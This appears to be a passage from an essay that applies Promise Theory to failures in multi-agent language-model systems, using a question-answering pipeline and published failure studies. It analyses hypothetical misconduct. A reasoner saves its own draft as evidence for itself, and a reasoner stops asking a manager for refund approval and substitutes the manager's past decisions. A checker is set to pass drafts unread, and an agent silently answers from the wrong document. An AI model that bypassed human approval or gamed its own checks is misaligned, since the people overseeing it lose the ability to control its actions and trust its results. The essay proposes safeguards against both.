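Burgess has two reservations. A mismatch of zero shows that the estimate and the model agree, but the theory has no clear definition of a correct answer. Probabilities also have to add up to 1, which is difficult to arrange among separate agents without a central controller. For example, one retriever may score a document 0.2 as its share among five candidates, while another gives 0.2 as a share among five hundred. The reasoner can't combine these scores without both totals.

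Burgess therefore sketches a version for simple agents, based on a tutorial by Rafal Bogacz. An animal estimates a distance from the light it receives. It works out only whether its estimate should go up or down, not how wrong it is, and changes the estimate by a small fixed step. Suppose the best estimate is 12.4 metres, the first guess is 10 and the step is 1 metre. The guesses go 10, 11, 12, 13, 12, 13, and keep alternating. Burgess expects a stable answer, and a running average of the guesses does settle near 12.5, but the guesses never settle. Smaller steps give a better estimate but take longer.

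The comparison is less apt on who sets the target. A CFEngine agent receives its target in a policy and changes the machine to match. In active inference, either side may change to match the other. If the reasoner's draft doesn't match the store, the reasoner could rewrite the draft, or it could save the draft in the store as a new document. Either way the mismatch disappears, and every claim in the answer now has a document to support it. To prevent the second, the designer has to make the store read-only for the reasoner.

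## What failure looks like when components follow local intentions

In many failures of composite systems, no component malfunctions. Each does something sensible given its own promises and information, but the user still gets a bad answer or none. For example, a reasoner may save its own draft in the store, where the draft then serves as evidence for itself. The reasoner meets its own target but defeats the designer's. Promise Theory distinguishes several ways this can happen. Researchers have separately catalogued what goes wrong when language models work in groups, which gives some evidence about which of these failures matter.

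### Incompatible promises

Suppose the retriever promises the reasoner that it will search at any time of day, and promises an administrator that it will take the index offline at noon to rebuild it. Each promise seems reasonable by itself, and neither receiver knows about the other promise, but the retriever can't keep both at noon.

*Promise Theory* suggests two ways to resolve this conflict. The retriever can make its promise conditional, and search except when it is rebuilding the index. This leaves the reasoner without search for a few minutes each day. Or the retriever can duplicate the resource, and search an old copy of the index while it builds the new one. This takes more storage, and searches may return slightly outdated passages.

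A receiver can have the opposite problem. If two retrievers send the reasoner different versions of a refund policy, one allowing 30 days and the other 14, the reasoner can't follow both. Bergstra and Burgess attribute this to an incomplete acceptance promise, in which the reasoner didn't specify how it would choose between versions. Promising to use the version with the later date would complete it.

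Promise Theory also distinguishes breaking a promise from not keeping it. If a power cut stops the retriever, it has not kept its promise to search. If it takes the index offline at noon, it has broken the promise, because that action is incompatible with searching. The distinction is useful for repairs. A backup supply would deal with the power cut, but the noon conflict will recur every day until somebody changes one of the promises. The distinction is less useful for assigning blame, because the book says that a broken promise implies an intended action but also counts cases where an agent oversteps a limit unconsciously.

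Comparing promise types is not enough to find such conflicts before the system runs. Under the book's rule, two promises from one agent to another are compatible if and only if they have different types, but promises of different types can conflict. Suppose the front end promises the user an answer within 12 seconds and also promises to show only answers that have passed the check. One promise concerns time and the other content, yet they conflict whenever the checker runs late. Promises of the same type can also be compatible, since the retriever can keep both "at most ten passages" and "at most six passages" by sending five. The book handles this case by letting a narrower promise take priority over a broader one. To find conflicts between promises of different types, a designer has to think through the circumstances in which each promise applies.

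### Promising more than capacity allows

An agent over-promises if it offers a service to more agents than it can serve at once. Burgess gives the example of 100 seats for 150 passengers. In the book's notation, the agent promises $n$ places to $p$ agents, with $p > n$.

Suppose the checker can examine three drafts at once and has promised its services to five reasoners. Bergstra and Burgess say this is no problem unless all five take up the offer. (Strictly, four would be enough.) If each reasoner needs the checker 40% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that four or five need it at once is

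$$5 \times 0.4^4 \times 0.6 + 0.4^5 \approx 8.7\%.$$

That may be acceptable. But if all five reasoners serve one office where most people ask their questions at nine in the morning, they will tend to need the checker at the same time, and the true figure will be much higher.

The book treats the excess demand as a queue. If $m$ agents want $n$ places at a given moment, $m - n$ of them wait, so with five reasoners and three places the queue has length two. If the checker can handle 20 drafts a minute and receives 25, the queue grows by 5 every minute. After an hour it contains 300 drafts, and a new one waits 15 minutes. The checker still examines every draft eventually, so it breaks its promise only if the promise included a time limit.

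### Deadlock

In the two-component deadlock, the retriever was waiting for search terms from the reasoner, while the reasoner was waiting for passages from the retriever. Longer loops are harder to notice, especially when the components have different owners. Suppose the reasoner will write a draft once the front end confirms the user's account. The front end will confirm the account once the checker has approved that type of question, and the checker will approve it only after seeing a sample draft. Each condition is reasonable, but together they keep all three components from acting.

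No component has broken a promise here, because none of the conditions has come true, so a monitor that counts broken promises would count none. The designer can instead draw a diagram with an arrow from each promise to whatever it waits for. Any closed loop is a possible deadlock, and a simple program can find the loops. But the designer needs to know all the conditions to draw the diagram, and each owner may know only its own.

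Burgess notes that ordinary trade has the same structure. A supplier delivers if the customer pays, and the customer pays if the supplier delivers, so one of them has to go first and accept the risk. The designer of the question-answering system has to decide which condition to drop. The front end could confirm accounts provisionally, at the risk of serving a few people who haven't paid. Or the checker could approve types of question without seeing a draft, at the risk of letting through bad answers. A component that proceeds after waiting 30 seconds also ends the deadlock, but it may drop the condition that protected the user.

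### Deception

Bergstra and Burgess define a deception as two incompatible intentions, one that the agent has made known and one that it hasn't. Suppose the vendor of a rented checker promises that the checker compares every draft with the passages, but has set it to pass drafts unread at busy times to save money. This is a deception because the hidden setting conflicts with the public promise. The checker with the bug that limited it to 500 words also let its users down, but that was a fault, not a deception, because its vendor had no second intention.

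According to the book, in general only the liar can detect a lie. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of one. If the designer sends drafts known to be bad, and the checker rejects 95% of them at night but only 40% at noon, its behaviour evidently changes with demand. A hidden setting would explain this, but so would an honest checker having too much work. The designer should end the contract in the first case and buy more capacity in the second, but the test results alone won't show which it is. The vendor's computing bills might, since a checker that really compares more drafts at noon also uses more computing then.

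This definition excludes many of the misleading statements that language models produce. A model that invents a citation may have no conflicting intention, declared or hidden, but it still misleads the user, who needs the same protection.

### A component that leaves its role

In the book, an agent's role comes from the promises it makes and receives. Observers identify roles from these promises, so nobody has to assign them beforehand. If the reasoner starts to search the web when the store has no answer, it has taken on a second role. This is a failure only if it had promised to use nothing but the store. In Promise Theory, naming a component "the reasoner" doesn't rule out other behavior, though designers tend to assume it does.

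Burgess describes a more worrying case, in which a machine agent is waiting for a person to reply. When the reply is late, the agent judges that the person hasn't kept a promise and is untrustworthy, so it goes elsewhere for the next step. He suggests that agents may come to prefer a stored record of past behaviour because it is faster than waiting for a fresh decision.

Suppose the reasoner also drafts letters that grant refunds, and a manager has to approve any refund above £500. The manager is often in meetings and takes 20 minutes to reply, but the reasoner counts any reply after one minute as late. It keeps a trust score for the manager, in which each new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result. A late reply counts as 0, so four of them lower the score from 0.9 to about 0.59. If the reasoner looks for an alternative whenever a score falls below 0.6, it stops asking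 the manager after the fourth late reply.

The alternative might be the manager's past decisions. Suppose the manager approved 96 of the last 100 refund requests. A program that always replies "approved" would answer immediately and would have matched 96% of those decisions. But it would also have approved the four refunds the manager stopped, and catching refunds like those was the reason for asking the manager.

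Each step here follows advice from elsewhere in Promise Theory, that agents should assess their suppliers and, under the Downstream Principle, arrange alternatives to any that might fail. The advice is sound for passages, because a good passage is equally useful from any source, but not for an approval, which has value only because the manager gave it. The designer therefore has to specify which promises have no substitute.

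The manager also never promised to reply within a minute. The reasoner assumed that deadline, and a stated deadline of an hour would have avoided the misunderstanding. A stronger safeguard is for the payment system to accept large refunds only with the manager's signature, which the reasoner can't produce. The reasoner could still go elsewhere but would gain nothing.

Burgess presents this case as a possibility, not a reported incident. He also claims that, without strict constraints, artificial agents "have nothing to gain from interacting with slow humans". That claim is too strong, because an agent has something to gain from anyone who controls what it needs.

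### A team without a common purpose

Burgess thinks that a team lasts only while its common purpose stands out above its members' other aims. When it no longer does, the members return to their own aims and the team reverts to a swarm. He cites war and post-war reconstruction, which gave people and businesses a shared purpose. As that purpose faded, businesses went back to seeking their own profit. These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, since many other things changed over the same decades.

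Something similar could easily happen to the question-answering system. For six months, the designer measures the share of answers that a document supports, then moves to another project. Each component's owner keeps their own measure and makes small changes that improve it. The retriever's owner values speed, so the retriever now stops after three passages. The reasoner's owner values fluent writing, the checker's owner counts drafts per minute, and the front end's owner counts returning users. Every component may still keep its promises as written, but nobody compares the final answers with the original purpose any more.

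It is odd to call the result a swarm, because these four components still do different jobs. The word fits better when the members are copies. Suppose eight copies of the reasoner work on a question with eight parts, and a dispatcher gives each copy a different part. If the dispatcher stops and each copy picks a part at random, the average number of parts that get an answer is

$$8\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^8\right) \approx 5.3.$$

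Although each copy works no worse than before, nearly three parts go unanswered on average, while others get two or three answers each. If every copy picks the easiest part, seven go unanswered.

In a footnote, Burgess says that designers can build a preference for certain goals permanently into a system, and that other concerns tend to erode the preference if they don't. In the example, this could mean that a program keeps measuring the share of supported answers after the designer leaves, and the owners have promised to act on the result.

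### Failure in good faith

According to Burgess, "All agents can act in good faith and still end up with an error." He is writing about misread messages, but the system can also fail when every component understands every message correctly.

Suppose that a reasoner resends its draft once if it gets no verdict within a minute, in case the message was lost. The checker can handle 20 drafts a minute and usually receives 15. A burst of questions raises this to 25 a minute for ten minutes. The queue grows by 5 drafts a minute, so after four minutes it contains 20, and new drafts wait a minute. The reasoners then start sending every draft twice, so the checker receives 50 a minute and the queue grows by 30 a minute.

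When the burst ends, the reasoners again write only 15 new drafts a minute. But they still send each one twice, so the checker receives 30, which is more than it can handle. The queue keeps growing until somebody intervenes. The checker has examined 20 drafts a minute throughout, and the reasoners have resent drafts as they promised. The designer could prevent this by having the checker discard duplicates.

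A promise diagram would include both the checker's capacity and the promise to resend, but it wouldn't reveal the danger unless somebody also worked out how the queue changes over time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. It concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, and that someone who can act on the consequences has to hear about them.

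### Failures measured in groups of language models

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on how groups of language-model agents fail. It covers seven open-source frameworks in which several agents share a task. One, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in different roles that design, write and test programs. The reported failure rates for six of the frameworks, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The researchers didn't test all six on the same tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank the frameworks.

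Annotators read more than 150 records of runs and built categories of failure from what they saw, rather than starting from a theory. Three of them then labelled the same five records independently. Their agreement was poor at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after they revised the definitions, although the agreement studies covered only 15 records in total. The researchers then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label records, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

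This process identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In the April 2025 version, which covers just over 200 runs, 41.8% of the failures concerned system specification and design, 36.9% misalignment between agents, and 21.3% the checking of results. Cemri and colleagues later expanded the collection to more than 1,600 runs. The table lists ten of the 14 kinds, with the two kinds of inadequate checking combined, and gives the closest Promise Theory description of each.

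| Failure | Share in the April 2025 version | Closest description in Promise Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 17.1% | No stable end state |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 14.0% | A declared intention that the agent doesn't keep |
| Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks | 13.5% | A promise to check that is missing or not kept |
| Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | Misunderstanding between agents |
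| Disobeying the task's specification | 11.0% | An instruction that the agent didn't accept or didn't follow |
| Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% | No stable end state |
| Withholding information | 1.7% | An offer that is missing or not kept |
| Disobeying an assigned role | 0.5% | Departure from a role |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | An acceptance that is missing or not kept |

Convergence is the part of Promise Theory that best matches these failures. Repeating steps and not recognising when to stop make up about 27% of them, and Burgess's advice to define an end state in advance addresses both. Missing or poor checks also fit the theory well.

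Other failures that the theory emphasises were rare or absent. Agents seldom disobeyed their roles or ignored each other's input, and the study has no category for deadlock or over-promising. The choice of systems may explain this. In several of them, a supervisor or a fixed sequence decides which agent acts next, which leaves little opportunity for deadlock. The study also covered only agents working autonomously, so it couldn't have found one that stopped waiting for a slow manager.

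Cemri and colleagues tried to repair some of the systems by specifying roles more clearly and changing how the agents were organised. They report that ChatDev improved by 15.6% but still failed often. They argue that the main problem is organisational, since even groups of capable people fail in a badly designed organisation, and they conjecture that better models won't be enough.

The conjecture is plausible for missing checks, but less so for an agent that repeats a step or acts against its own reasoning. Those last two failures could be weaknesses of the models, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3. Running the same frameworks with current models would test the conjecture, since any failures that remained would be more likely to have organisational causes.

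### Failures inside agents and between them

Some failures of a group start in a single agent. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 runs of models carrying out tasks and found four recurring patterns. The models acted before inspecting the data, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, let irrelevant data distract them, and made execution errors such as malformed commands when tasks became demanding. In the second pattern, a reasoner asked about the 2023 contract might find only the 2022 one and answer from that without saying so.

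In Promise Theory, this is an unkept promise if the reasoner had promised to report missing documents. The theory doesn't explain why the reasoner made the substitution, because it doesn't cover what happens inside an agent. A designer who wants to prevent such errors has to study the model.

The theory does better with failures that occur when one agent hands work to another. *MASLab* (2025), a common code base for multi-agent systems, gives an example from a framework called AgentVerse, in which a model has to propose a set number of agents for a task and list them in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, format errors caused 57% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a general knowledge test. The rest were wrong answers. In Promise Theory's terms, the model's reply fell outside what the next step had promised to accept, so the handoff failed.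 *MASLab* chose this case because it was an outlier, so the percentages don't apply to multi-agent systems in general.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a classification called AgentAsk that focuses on these handovers. Each of its four categories has a close counterpart in Burgess's account. Data gaps correspond to the part of an offer that the receiver can't take, referential drift to words that change meaning between agents, signal corruption to distortion by an intermediary, and capability gaps to promises beyond an agent's capacity. Both classifications place failures at the handovers, but neither gives a reason to expect one kind more often than another.

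*MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing these systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, as with the checker that replies "passed" without reading. It also asked three additional models to judge the causes of failure from the final responses and the correct answers, and they disagreed about the details. Their disagreement fits Burgess's view that each observer makes its own assessment, and it is a reason to treat percentages from any automatically labelled collection with caution.

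### How the form of coordination matters

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links particular failures to the way agents are organised. It describes three cases in which agents estimated a probability. When they criticised each other's estimates, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence, and the group committed to a confident estimate anyway. When they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint of their views.

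The first and third cases show a loss of calibration. If one agent has good evidence for 10% and another has misread the question and says 70%, a consensus of 40% looks more coherent than their disagreement but is worse than the first agent's estimate. In the second case, each agent relied on the one before it. A promise diagram would help there by showing that no agent had promised to check the evidence. It would help less in the other two cases, because the agents may all have promised to consider each other's views and sincerely believed they had done so.

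The paper suggests that designers may be able to predict from a system's specification alone which failures it will tend to have. Three cases are not enough to establish this, but it is the right goal, and also a goal of Promise Theory.

### Prediction or renaming

Failures are easy to describe in terms of promises after they have happened. If two agents didn't share a fact, we can say either that a promise to share it was missing or that an agent didn't keep that promise. One of these descriptions will fit almost any failure, so the fit is little evidence for the theory.

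Some of Burgess's claims predate this evidence. He had promoted stable end states since the 1990s, long before agents built on language models were getting stuck in loops. His warning that copies of one model may misunderstand each other also agrees with later experiments. But he did not estimate how common any failure would be, and someone who read only his work would probably expect more trouble from agents leaving their roles than Cemri and colleagues found.

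The evidence is also too weak to rank the causes of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures, but it studied only runs that ended with a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the same problems are as common in successful runs. If agents withheld information in 30% of both failed and successful runs, for example, withholding probably wouldn't explain why some runs fail. The paper also notes that several causes can interact in one failure, and that its results may not extend to the full range of real systems.

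Applications of Promise Theory don't yet settle the matter either. CFEngine 3 manages files and settings, so its record is weak evidence about open-ended reasoning. Burgess's April paper ends by advising designers of agent systems to define the intended outcome in detail, identify the languages the agents understand, find out what each agent can do and will accept, allow only safe configurations, schedule checks, watch how agents make assessments, and arrange backups. This would probably help with many of the failures in the table, but the paper presents its results "without referring to specific implementations", so it doesn't test the advice on any system of language models.

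A fair test would require the analyst to commit to a diagram before the system runs. Suppose the system has 40 handovers between agents, and the analyst uses Promise Theory to mark the 10 with missing or conflicting promises. If failures fell evenly across the handovers, about a quarter would occur at the marked ones. A much larger share would be evidence that the diagram helped predict where failures occur. An experienced engineer with an ordinary checklist should also mark 10, because the theory is useful only if it finds weak points that the engineer would miss, or finds them sooner.
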